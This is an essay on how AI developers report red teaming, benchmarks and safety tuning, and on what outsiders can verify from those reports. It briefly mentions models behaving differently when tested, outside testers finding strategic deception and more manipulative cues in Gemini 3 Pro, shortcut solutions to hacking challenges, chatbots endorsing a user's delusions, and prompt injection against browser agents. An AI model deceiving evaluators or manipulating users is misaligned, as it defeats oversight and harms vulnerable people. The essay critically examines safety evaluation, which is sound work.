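# How AI companies report red teaming, safety benchmarks and safety tuning, and how far the reports can be verified

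## The steps companies describe, and what verifying them would mean

AI companies tend to describe the same few safety measures when they release a model. They ask outside experts what could go wrong, attack their own system to find its weaknesses (red teaming), test it on fixed sets of prompts (safety benchmarks) and train it further so that it behaves better (safety tuning). They also put filters around it and mark the images or sound it produces so that people can recognise them as AI-generated. They report much of this in a system card (some companies call it a model card), the document they publish with the model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes publishing such cards as common practice, but finds that developers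 differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

A system card is a company's account of its own work, most of which the public did not see. Whether outsiders can confirm the account depends on what they want to confirm.

### One imagined release

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that can also draw pictures. It asks several psychiatrists what could go wrong, and one warns that a person who is losing touch with reality may find a companion in the chatbot that agrees with everything they say. Nobody has seen this happen yet, but the company now knows to look for it.

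The next step is red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, so that the developer finds the weakness before somebody else exploits it. For example, a tester might play a frightened user and find that, after about twenty messages, the chatbot agrees that the user's neighbours are spying on him.

One bad conversation doesn't show how common the problem is, so the company builds a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts or tasks with a scoring rule. It writes 1,000 similar conversations and tests the chatbot on them. A grader, the person or model that judges the responses, marks 80 of them as harmful. The harm rate, the share of trials with a harmful output, is 8%.

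The company then tries to lower that number. Safety tuning is further training on examples or rewards that make a model's answers follow safety rules. Here the examples are replies that stay kind without endorsing the belief. After tuning, the harm rate on the benchmark drops to 2%. The company then adds a safety filter, a separate program that blocks or changes harmful inputs or outputs without changing the model. The filter catches half of the remaining harmful cases, which lowers the rate to 1%. Bengio and colleagues call this layering defence in depth. If one safeguard fails, another may still prevent the harm.

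For pictures, the company embeds a watermark, which is a signal that software can detect, and attaches signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record of where the file came from. These provenance controls address the risk that people will mistake a generated picture for a photograph, but they do nothing for the man with the neighbours.

Finally, someone at the company decides that a harm rate of 1% is acceptable, and the company releases the chatbot with a system card. Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no established mechanism for validating that decision before a release.

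Some real releases look much like this. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes a five-step process in which the company defines the possible harms, measures them, reviews its definitions with outside mental health and safety experts, and trains the model further. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT, and that the updated model produced 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour.

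### Looking for failures and counting them

People easily confuse red teaming with benchmarking because both involve sending difficult prompts to a model and judging the replies. A benchmark's builder decides in advance which failure to count, while a red-teamer may not know beforehand what the failure looks like and can change course mid-conversation when a reply seems odd.

Microsoft's red team lists the difference between red teaming and benchmarking among its main lessons. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks measure harms that have already been defined, so they help little when a model gains a new ability, such as greater persuasiveness, whose harms nobody has yet described. Red teaming takes far more human effort but can reveal a new category of harm, which can then be used to build a new benchmark.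 Benchmarks make it possible to compare several models on the same test. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, with evaluations aimed mainly at known risks and red teaming at both known and unknown ones.

A red-team finding proves that a failure exists, but not how often it occurs. Model outputs are partly random, so a prompt that produces something harmful once may not do so again. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that a team often can't tell how likely a repeat is, or why the failure happened. Teams can estimate the rate by repeating the test and counting the failures. When the Microsoft team probed an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Red teaming can therefore include the kind of measurement usually associated with benchmarks. Some developers also run a fixed collection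 of attacks and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that produce the forbidden output. This figure may appear under the heading of red teaming, but like a benchmark score, it covers only the attacks in the collection.

The term "red-teaming" is also loose. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed recent exercises and the research literature and found significant open questions about what AI red-teaming means. They think that it may be valuable but that offering it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on measuring AI's real-world effects, includes exercises in which members of the public try out a system under controlled conditions. According to Bengio and colleagues, the factors that can change the result include who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack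 they run, and which tools the model can use.

The sentence "we red teamed the model" could describe two contractors working over a weekend or forty specialists working for two months. A claim this vague is hard to check because almost any amount of testing would make it true.

### Where the sequence comes from

Much of the shared vocabulary goes back to two American documents from 2023, which gave companies a common way to organize and promise practices that already existed. Microsoft had set up its AI red team in 2018, and Google researchers had proposed model cards in 2019.

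The earlier one is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's standards agency, and its framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the framework, divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, roles and responsibility for decisions.
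- **Map** means working out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong.
- **Measure** means analysing and tracking those risks, with numbers or without.
- **Manage** means deciding what to do about them, including whether to go ahead at all, and then monitoring the system in use.

In the imagined release, the psychiatrist's warning belongs to NIST's map function, the red team and the benchmark to measure, and the tuning, the filter and the marks on the images to manage. Google's own report uses the same four functions as headings. NIST's actions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order, and NIST expects organisations to go back and forth between the functions, so the order of steps in the chatbot example is a simplification.

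In the measure function, NIST asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and tools, evaluate whether their measuring methods are effective, demonstrate performance under conditions similar to those of actual use, and monitor the system once it is in operation. It also says that regular assessments should involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". A company can therefore follow the guidance using only its own staff, and can document its results without publishing them. NIST is now revising version 1.0, after the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it, among other things, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

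On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) names as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is the second document and includes the promise to publish. Three of its eight commitments match steps in the chatbot story.

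The companies committed to internal and external red teaming, drawing on independent experts, for all major public releases within scope. This testing would cover areas including misuse, societal risks and national security. They also committed to "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for audio and visual content, but not for text or for content readily distinguishable from reality. Finally, they committed to publish reports on all significant new model releases within scope, including the safety evaluations they had conducted and the results of adversarial testing. They need to disclose evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as is responsible.

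The scope is narrower than a quick reading suggests. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the frontier of the day, with GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2 among the examples. The companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. None of the eight mentions safety tuning or safety filters. None sets a harm rate that a model must stay below, and none gives an outsider the job of checking whether the published reports are accurate. A company could keep the promise on red teaming and on reporting to the letter, and readers would still have only its word for what the red team found. (Researchers who later scored the companies found that they had kept the commitments unevenly.)

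### Three questions of verification

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. This definition is useful because the verifier has to specify the claim. For a safety step, there are at least three claims to check: that the company carried out the step as described, that the step would have found a problem if one existed, and that it reduced harm in use.

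The chatbot's system card reports a benchmark of 1,000 conversations and a final harm rate of 1%. To check that the company ran the test as described, an outsider would need records of the conversations, the grader's decisions, the date, and the exact version of the model. Readers of a system card can seldom rule out that the company ran the test three weeks before release and then changed the model, or that it ran the test twice and reported the better result. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely contains enough detail to determine the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

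Even if the records are in order and the company did everything it described, the test can miss failures. Suppose all 1,000 conversations are in English and none is longer than thirty messages. If the chatbot goes wrong mostly in conversations of a hundred messages or more, the test will miss most of the problem, however honestly and carefully the company ran it. A test can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000, yet it would occur about a hundred times a day if the chatbot had a million conversations daily.

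Red teams have the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues write that finding no risk does not mean that the risk is low, and that teams with little access or few resources often miss bugs. A newer problem, they add, is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A better way to judge a test is to check whether it can find faults, for instance by running it on a version of the chatbot that the company knows is faulty.

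Suppose the benchmark does include long conversations in several languages, that it caught the failure, and that tuning cut the harm rate from 8% to 2%. This wouldn't show that harm in real use fell by three quarters, because the benchmark's conversations are hard cases that the company wrote, and real users write differently. OpenAI built its own tests of mental health conversations around cases where its existing models did not yet respond well, and it says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

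The tuned chatbot may also have become so cautious that it turns away people who want help, which the benchmark doesn't measure. To show that the change reduced harm in use, the company would need evidence such as samples of real conversations scored the same way before and after it, along with some account of what else changed in between. Even that evidence, like OpenAI's reduction of 65–80%, would measure bad responses rather than harm to the people who received them. More generally, Bengio and colleagues say that evidence is lacking on how much safeguards reduce these risks in the real world.

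Harm could also fall after a badly designed test, for example because the company closed the accounts of its most abusive users in the same month. The fall would then not be evidence that the test was well designed.

### Which evidence bears on which question

The claims a reader can verify therefore depend on the source. In the table, an outside assessor is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety evidence.

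| Kind of evidence | Did the company carry out the step as described? | Would the step have found a problem? | Did it reduce harm in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own reports | The claim itself, without confirmation | Only with enough detail about the test | Only with measurements from real use |
| Studies of those reports | Gaps and vague claims, but no view of the work | Whether readers have enough detail to judge | Whether companies offer any such evidence |
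| Experiments on the methods | No | Yes, for the method under study | Partly, where conditions resemble real use |
| Outside assessors' findings | Yes, as far as their access goes | Yes, if they can run tests of their own | Rarely, without data on use |
| Incidents | Sometimes, when an investigation opens the records | Yes, where a test missed the failure | Proof of harm, but not of a trend |
| Legal powers of inspection | Yes, where the law compels access to records | Yes, where a regulator can test the model | Possibly, where the law reaches data on use |

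A "yes" in the table can reflect very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the organisation as a whole, and at the highest level could rule out significant deception. They place the best current practice at level 1 and think the most advanced developers should aim for level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

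## What companies say in their own reports

Google says it has published a report on responsible AI every year since it adopted its AI Principles in 2018. Its February 2025 and February 2026 reports cover nearly every step in the story of the imagined chatbot, so they are good examples of what a company's own account contains.

The 2025 report follows NIST's four functions. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) replaces those headings with seven elements: research, policies and frameworks, testing, mitigation, launch review and reporting, monitoring and enforcement, and governance forums. Most of the work looks the same under both sets of headings. Testing is roughly what NIST calls "measure", mitigation is a large part of "manage", and research covers much of "map". Readers comparing the two years have to match up the steps themselves.

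Google makes three kinds of statements about red teaming, safety benchmarks and safety tuning. Some give counts of activity, such as the number of red-teaming exercises. Others report results, such as a model passing its tests. Many describe a process, such as the reviews a product goes through before launch. Counts and descriptions of process can be accurate without showing whether the work found anything.

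### Counts of activity

Google's Content Adversarial Red Team looks for ways to make the company's products generate harmful content. In its 2025 report, Google said the team had run more than 150 exercises, but didn't say over what period. In 2025 alone, the team ran more than 350, covering text, audio, images, video and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user). Google doesn't define an exercise, so the higher count may not mean the team did more testing. An exercise could be one afternoon with one product or a month's work by ten people, and the count would also rise if the team split the same work into smaller exercises.

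The bigger gap is that Google doesn't say in either report how many failures its red teams found, how severe they were, or what share it fixed. It doesn't describe any of the failures, although it says the testing is meant to find risks that standard evaluations might miss. The published figure of 350 exercises would be the same if they had turned up 40 serious failures and Google had fixed 38 before launch, or if they had turned up 4,000 and Google had fixed half. In 2025 Google also launched a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI products. It explains which flaws interest it most, but not how many reports it has received.

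One page of the 2025 report is headed "Summary of our responsible AI outcomes to date". The figures on it are more than 300 research papers, $120 million for AI education and training, and 19,000 security professionals who have taken an online risk self-assessment. All of these figures describe things Google or its users did, which may well have made AI safer, but none of them measures safety.

Google does publish outcomes for the benefits of AI, which take up four of the sixteen pages in its 2026 report. It writes that its flood forecasts in Nigeria helped more than 3,250 households evacuate and secure their belongings before the water came, with a 90% drop in food insecurity. It also describes how its model for detecting diabetic eye disease was validated on past cases and then tested in a large prospective study in India and Thailand. It would be a little unfair to demand the same from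 a red team, since nobody can interview the people whom a prevented failure would have harmed, but counting the failures a red team found is far easier than counting the harms it prevented.

### Results without a scale

The clearest statement of a result in the 2025 report concerns Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download. Google tested Gemma in several ways:

- People judged its answers to prompts about child abuse, harassment, violence and hate speech.
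- Academic datasets measured how far it reproduced stereotypes.
- Automated tests checked whether it repeated material from its training data, including personal information.
- Further tests looked for dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical or biological weapons.

The results, Google writes, were "within acceptable thresholds" for meeting its internal policies. It refers readers to Gemma's model cards for an outline of the tests, but the report itself contains neither the thresholds nor the scores. The company behind the imagined chatbot accepted a harm rate of 1%, and a reader who thinks that 1% is too high can say so. With Gemma, the reader can't tell whether Google accepted 0.1% or 5%, so there is nothing to disagree with. (Google adds that one Gemma model got strong results on AILuminate, an outside benchmark.)

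In 2026, Google mostly reports its results as comparisons with its own earlier models. It calls Gemini 3, its main model family at the time, "our most secure model yet", and writes that Gemini 3 went through the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model. Both statements could be true even if Gemini 3 were still easy to misuse.

### Descriptions of process

In its 2025 report, Google wrote only that executives with expertise in responsible AI assess test results, safeguards and risks before deciding on a launch. The 2026 report is more informative about launch reviews because it names the bodies involved. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, approves the release of models. Products built on those models go through centralised risk reviews and several forums of their own. A separate council of senior Google managers and members of the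 board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on long-term risks.

Google reports roughly who decides on a launch, but not how often a review has delayed, changed or stopped one. A committee that approves everything might be a formality, or it might be so strict that teams fix their problems before they come to it. The number of refusals alone wouldn't show which is true, but it would at least show whether the committee ever refuses.

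Companies sometimes describe their process in enough detail for outsiders to check part of the account. Google released NotebookLM, a research and writing assistant, in stages. Staff used it first, then 50 trusted testers kept diaries, then people in the United States could join a waitlist, and later Google made it available in more than 200 countries and territories. Anyone can confirm the public stages, but not the diaries. Google says that user feedback led to safety improvements but gives no example.

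The 2026 report similarly describes an agent in the Chrome browser that can carry out tasks on websites. A separate model reviews each action the agent proposes and can veto it. Another program checks every page for indirect prompt injection, or instructions hidden in a page to take control of the agent. The user has to confirm payments and social media posts. An outsider can check in Chrome whether the confirmation appears, but not how often the reviewing model lets a bad action through, which Google doesn't report. Some of the work described in this part of the report is unfinished. Google is "currently implementing" agents that monitor other agents during tests, and is still "developing the capability" to test agents over long interactions that use personal data.

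### Fifty experts and AlphaFold 3

Outside advice comes first in the sequence, and the 2025 report illustrates it with a full case study of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of molecules and how they interact. The model could speed up drug discovery, but it might also help someone make a biological weapon. Google writes that it consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields including virology, DNA synthesis and national security while developing AlphaFold.

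Google and outside experts then assessed the ethics and safety of AlphaFold 3, including how likely each risk and benefit was and how much it would matter. They compared the model with the Protein Data Bank, an existing archive of molecular structures, and with other AI tools for biology. This comparison is sensible because the extra danger from a new model depends on what people could already do without it. A council of senior staff reviewed the assessment and gave further feedback.

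Google doesn't say what any of the 50 experts advised, so readers can't tell how many approved of the release plan or objected to it. Google writes that scientists can use "the majority" of the model's capabilities free of charge. That limit may reflect the experts' advice, or it may have been a purely commercial choice. The case study supports the claim that the consultation took place and gives some idea of its quality, but it doesn't show what effect the consultation had.

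### One claim in three documents

In its 2026 progress report, Google says its evaluations of Gemini 3 showed less sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user too readily), more resistance to prompt injection and better protection against cyber misuse. The report gives no figures for any of the three, but it is a summary, so it is fair to look for them in the underlying documents.

Google DeepMind's eight-page *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) mentions neither sycophancy nor prompt injection. It gives the results of five automated tests of safety and tone, each as a change from the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For example, the score for safety in text conversations changed by −10.4%, and the score for safety in answers about images changed by +3.1%, which the card labels "non-egregious". Google DeepMind marks improvements in green and regressions in red, and considers the new model better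 overall on both safety and tone. Staff reviewed the losses by hand and judged that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious, but the card doesn't define "egregious".

A change without a starting point is hard to interpret. Suppose that −10.4% means a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of answers that broke the safety policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro must then have broken it on at least 10.4% of the test prompts. The new model's rate could be anywhere from zero upwards. If the old rate was 12%, the new one is 1.6% and most of the problem has gone. If the old rate was 40%, the new one is still almost 30%. (As with the chatbot's benchmark, neither would be a harm rate for everyday use.)

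The card's account of human red teaming is even shorter. Gemini 3 Pro met the required launch thresholds for child safety, but the card again doesn't give the thresholds. The red teams saw "similar or improved" performance on content safety generally. Google DeepMind also names two main remaining risks: people can still talk the model out of its safety rules, and its behaviour may degrade over conversations with many turns, which a benchmark of short conversations would miss. The card includes no measurement of either risk.

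The most detailed reporting is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It sets a lower alert threshold for each one, to give warning before a model reaches that level.

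Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro gives numbers and a method for its cyber tests. The model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. It had 75 attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough for the challenge to count as solved. In two of the 11, it found a shortcut that the designers hadn't intended, but the company's experts thought it could probably have solved them without it. It also attempted 13 newer challenges that simulate complete attacks, but solved none from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but not the critical level. The company also warned that the newer model had better tools and more steps, so the comparison with older models isn't strictly like for like.

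This account is detailed enough for a specialist to question, for instance, whether 75 attempts are enough when a determined attacker could make thousands. But the numbers measure how good the model is at hacking, while the claim in the progress report was about protection against misuse. On protection, Google DeepMind explains which requests the model should refuse, lists its filters and training methods, and writes that red teams "continually test" them. It doesn't give the share of attacks that the safeguards stopped. For prompt injection, it lists defences and refers to a blog post. Sycophancy doesn't come up. The three documents contain a good deal of information about Gemini 3 but no figure for any of the three gains.

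The longest document also contains bad news that the shorter ones leave out. In a study with 610 participants, some people talked with a chatbot that tried to change their views while others read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card includes this result but omits Google DeepMind's finding, from separate tests, that the new model used manipulative cues more often, even when nobody had told it to persuade anyone. It also omits outside testers' finding that the model has "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind's specialists judged severe harm very unlikely because the model is poor at avoiding detection. They may be right, but people who read only the card wouldn't learn of the risk they assessed.

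Outside testing and some internal testing used a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind relied on its general capability tests to conclude that the final version wasn't materially different. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but Gemini 3 Pro, which was assessed under a revised framework, did not. The company describes the new framework as better calibrated to real-world harm. The report doesn't show how Gemini 3 Pro would have scored under the old one.

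This three-layer arrangement doesn't guarantee the same detail for every model. Google DeepMind says on its *Frontier Safety* page that its safety reports contain the full results and its model cards summarise them. But the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for how the model was evaluated and which safety policies applied. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on new models, complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run its frontier safety tests on the new model but published only a quick summary of them.

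The table sets out what Google reports for each step across all of these documents.

| Step | What Google reports | Sort of statement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside advice | More than 50 experts on AlphaFold | Count and process | What they advised and what changed |
| Red teaming | Over 150 exercises by early 2025, over 350 during 2025 | Count | Failures found, their severity, the share fixed |
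| Safety benchmarks | Gemma within thresholds; Gemini 3 Pro compared with 2.5 Pro | Result | The thresholds and the actual harm rates |
| Safety tuning and filters | The methods in use | Process | Harm rates with and without them |
| Provenance controls | Watermarks and metadata on generated content | Process | Error rates in use |
| Launch review | The forums and what they consider | Process | Launches that a review delayed or stopped |
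| Monitoring after launch | User feedback, logs, social media | Process | Problems found and harm rates in use |

### Other companies, and a common set of questions

Companies leave out different things. OpenAI's addendum on sensitive conversations gives a count of experts too, but it also reports a measured drop in poor responses, a before-and-after comparison that the AlphaFold case study lacks. The drop doesn't show what the experts contributed, since OpenAI also trained the model further. Microsoft's red team, in its paper on 100 products, described individual tests, such as the one for gender bias, in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.

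Comparisons like these are awkward because each company chooses its own subject and format. The *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which opened in February 2025, is one attempt to fix this. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they identify, test and manage risks. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the framework and publishes the answers in full under each company's name. The framework is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries started in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That process also produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

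CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that pledged to join the first round. Nineteen organisations took part, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By the end of the first year, 25 companies had published reports.

The questions are often good. One asks whether a company uses quantitative or qualitative measures of risk and, if so, "with what caveats". Another asks how tests inform the company's actions. In Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer about measures lists benchmarks, risk areas and a rewards programme, but no caveats. In the answer about actions, Google says it tests rigorously at every layer and refers back to an earlier answer, but gives no example of a test that led to a change.

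Much of the rest of Google's questionnaire answers repeats the progress report it had published two months earlier, often word for word, though without the figure of 150 exercises. In a PDF copy of the answers, Google (2025) links its description of red teaming to the matching page of the progress report. The questionnaire is therefore only partly a second source. Among the additions, Google explains that some of the outside groups testing Gemini 1.5, an earlier model, worked full time while others spent one or two days a week, and that some probed the model by hand while others built automated tests.

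The OECD doesn't claim to have checked what the companies report. It says that participation is voluntary and doesn't amount to compliance with other frameworks. CADE adds that being on the OECD's list of participants is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

Version 2.0 of the framework came out in May 2026. It is open to companies that only use AI as well as those that develop it, and the OECD hopes that more small businesses will take part. More than 50 companies have pledged to complete it, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). The French magazine Alliancy, in *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, reports that the new version has more closed questions, and different questions for model developers, application developers and companies that deploy AI. Closed answers are easier to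 compare, but they can leave out more. For example, Google answered "yes" to a question in the first version about whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks, but a company that read one incident report a year could have given the same answer.

### The case for saying less

Companies have good reasons to publish summaries, most obviously that few people will read 25 pages on one model's frontier tests. Google describes its model cards as having a "nutrition label" format, which gives developers and policymakers the key information quickly. The template its researchers proposed in 2019 had fields for test data, metrics and results for different groups of people. Google says its recent cards put more weight on clarity and practical use.

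The argument works best when the longer document is available at the same time, which isn't always the case. When Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it promised in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 models became generally available, although people were already using the preview. The comparison with food also supports giving figures, because a nutrition label is short but still states the grams of salt rather than saying "salt within acceptable thresholds".

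Security is a better reason for withholding details. A list of the prompts that defeated a filter would help others get past it, and detailed answers about pathogens could be dangerous in themselves. Published test questions also lose their value because they can end up in the training data of later models. The voluntary commitments of 2023 let companies withhold details of dangerous capabilities on these grounds. But security mostly justifies withholding the attacks. The number of failures a red team found last year, sorted by severity and by whether the company has fixed them, probably wouldn't help an attacker much. The company could leave serious flaws out of the count until it has fixed them.

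Another reason companies withhold information is to protect trade secrets. The methods and data behind a model are valuable to competitors, and even the 2019 template for model cards allowed that details of the training data might be impossible to provide. The Hiroshima questionnaire includes a question about how companies protect trade secrets, as part of good practice. Again, though, this is a better reason to withhold how a company builds its model and filters than how often they fail. A company's real fear may be that it will look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. A common questionnaire could ease that understandable worry by requesting the same figures from every company.

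Even without outside checks, a company's own report puts a dated claim on record, which people can compare with what the company does later. It can also be good evidence when the company admits something that makes it look worse. Google DeepMind had little to gain from writing that its new model used manipulative cues more often than the old one, or that outside testers had caught the new model deceiving people, so there isn't much reason to doubt either statement. Favourable claims need more support, and how much a reader should trust them depends partly on whether anyone could prove them wrong. An outside tester with access to the model and the 13 simulated attacks could show that a score of zero was wrong, but would have to ask Google how it measured security before disputing "our most secure model yet".

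## What studies of the reports find missing

Google's reports leave out thresholds, harm rates and most of what its red teams found. To see whether other companies leave out the same things, researchers list what a good report would contain and score each company's documents against the list. Three recent studies did this for most of the large developers, each to answer a different question.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked how open companies are about their main foundation model (a large general-purpose model used to build products), from its training data to its users. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) asked what companies promise to do about catastrophic risks. They wrote the study at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, and adapted their criteria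 from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on topics from safety tests to whistleblowing and asked outside experts to grade it.

| Study | Companies | Checklist | Who scored | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
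| Wan and colleagues | 13 | 100 indicators, one point each | Two members of the research team | Average 41 out of 100; IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | 65 weighted criteria | The researchers themselves | Median 18%; Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | 37 indicators, no fixed weights | Seven outside experts | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |

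A company can do well on one index and badly on another because they measure different things. OpenAI came second of nine in the safety index, but second to last among the six companies in all three editions of the transparency index. The safety index's reviewers gave OpenAI credit for testing for a broad range of risks. The transparency index has 34 indicators on how a company built its model, and OpenAI scored at most three out of 34 on them.

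### The same gaps across companies

Most large developers now publish some safety tests, but according to Wan and colleagues, they often disclose too little about how they ran them for an outsider to repeat them. Wan and colleagues count a risk evaluation as repeatable only if the company publishes its code and prompts. Only some developers let outside evaluators test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions may score well without being any more capable.

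The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on risk assessment using six indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release and independent review. No company got higher than a C+, and four got an F. The reviewers found that almost no company has anyone independent check its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and other companies disclose little about whether their testers are free to publish. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its own staff's use of the model, saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

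The frontier safety frameworks have a similar problem with thresholds. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they are willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, much as Google did with Gemma. Most companies also scored near zero on committing to look for risks not yet identified, even though finding such risks is the main advantage of red teaming over benchmarks. Their frameworks tend to cover only categories fixed in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

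The SaferAI researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 companies had written down for each criterion. So 36 of the 82 points between the median and a perfect score are for things that at least one company already promises. The other 46 are for things that none of them fully promises, and for those it is more reasonable to ask whether the standards of nuclear power are too strict for such a young field. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural at this stage.

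The difference is largest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The best practices there add up to 75%, but the median is 20%. Companies could copy much of this from each other, or from banks and airlines, without any new research. For analysing and evaluating risk, the best practices reach only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do some of it well. (Promises are cheap, of course. A company that copied every one of them would have a better framework without necessarily having a safer model.)

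### Comparing one year with the next

Reading documents works especially well when a company has published two versions of the same promise, because anyone can compare them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Anthropic, for example, first committed to pausing and later promised to consider it, depending on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) sensibly led with these retreats rather than with the grades, which depend on who gives them.

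The comparison doesn't explain why the wording changed. A company may drop a test because it was a poor guide to danger, or because the next model was about to fail it. Google DeepMind, which assessed Gemini 3 Pro under a revised framework, gave the first kind of reason. Stelling and colleagues point out that unless companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment. They also worry that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. These companies could then all lower their standards together without breaking their own rules.

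Average scores are a much poorer guide to change. The average in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that companies became far more secretive, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and 55 were new. Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* says that the team made the standards stricter for several indicators. The number of companies that sent in reports on themselves also fell, from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. Mistral, whose score dropped by 37 points, was among those that stopped.

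Part of the fall is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published how much computing power and energy it used to train its model and how much carbon the training emitted, but in 2025 it didn't. To find out how much of the rest is real, someone would have to score the 2024 documents against the 2025 checklist.

### STREAM, a checklist for a single evaluation

Readers of a system card usually want to know whether to believe a particular result, and scores for whole companies don't help much with that. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, to help readers judge individual results, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 items and covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology.

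Suppose the company behind the imagined chatbot runs such a test. It writes 200 questions that each describe a failed laboratory procedure and ask the model why it failed. Another model grades the answers. The system card reports a score of 61%, which is below the company's level of concern. Of the 28 items, 23 apply to a test that uses a model as the grader and people for comparison.

Under STREAM, a company should first explain which ability the test measures and how that ability could lead to harm, and give a sample question with the model's response. It should also state which result, if any, would show that the model has the dangerous ability or lacks it. If the threshold was 65%, a score of 61% is close enough to worry about, but the reader of this card doesn't know the threshold.

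The company next gives the number and type of questions and the scoring method, and explains how it wrote the marking criteria and checked their quality. It names the model that marked the answers, lists any changes it made to that model, describes the marking process, and says whether it compared the marks with those of people or other grading models. If experts had marked the answers instead, the company would describe them, how they worked and how often they agreed.

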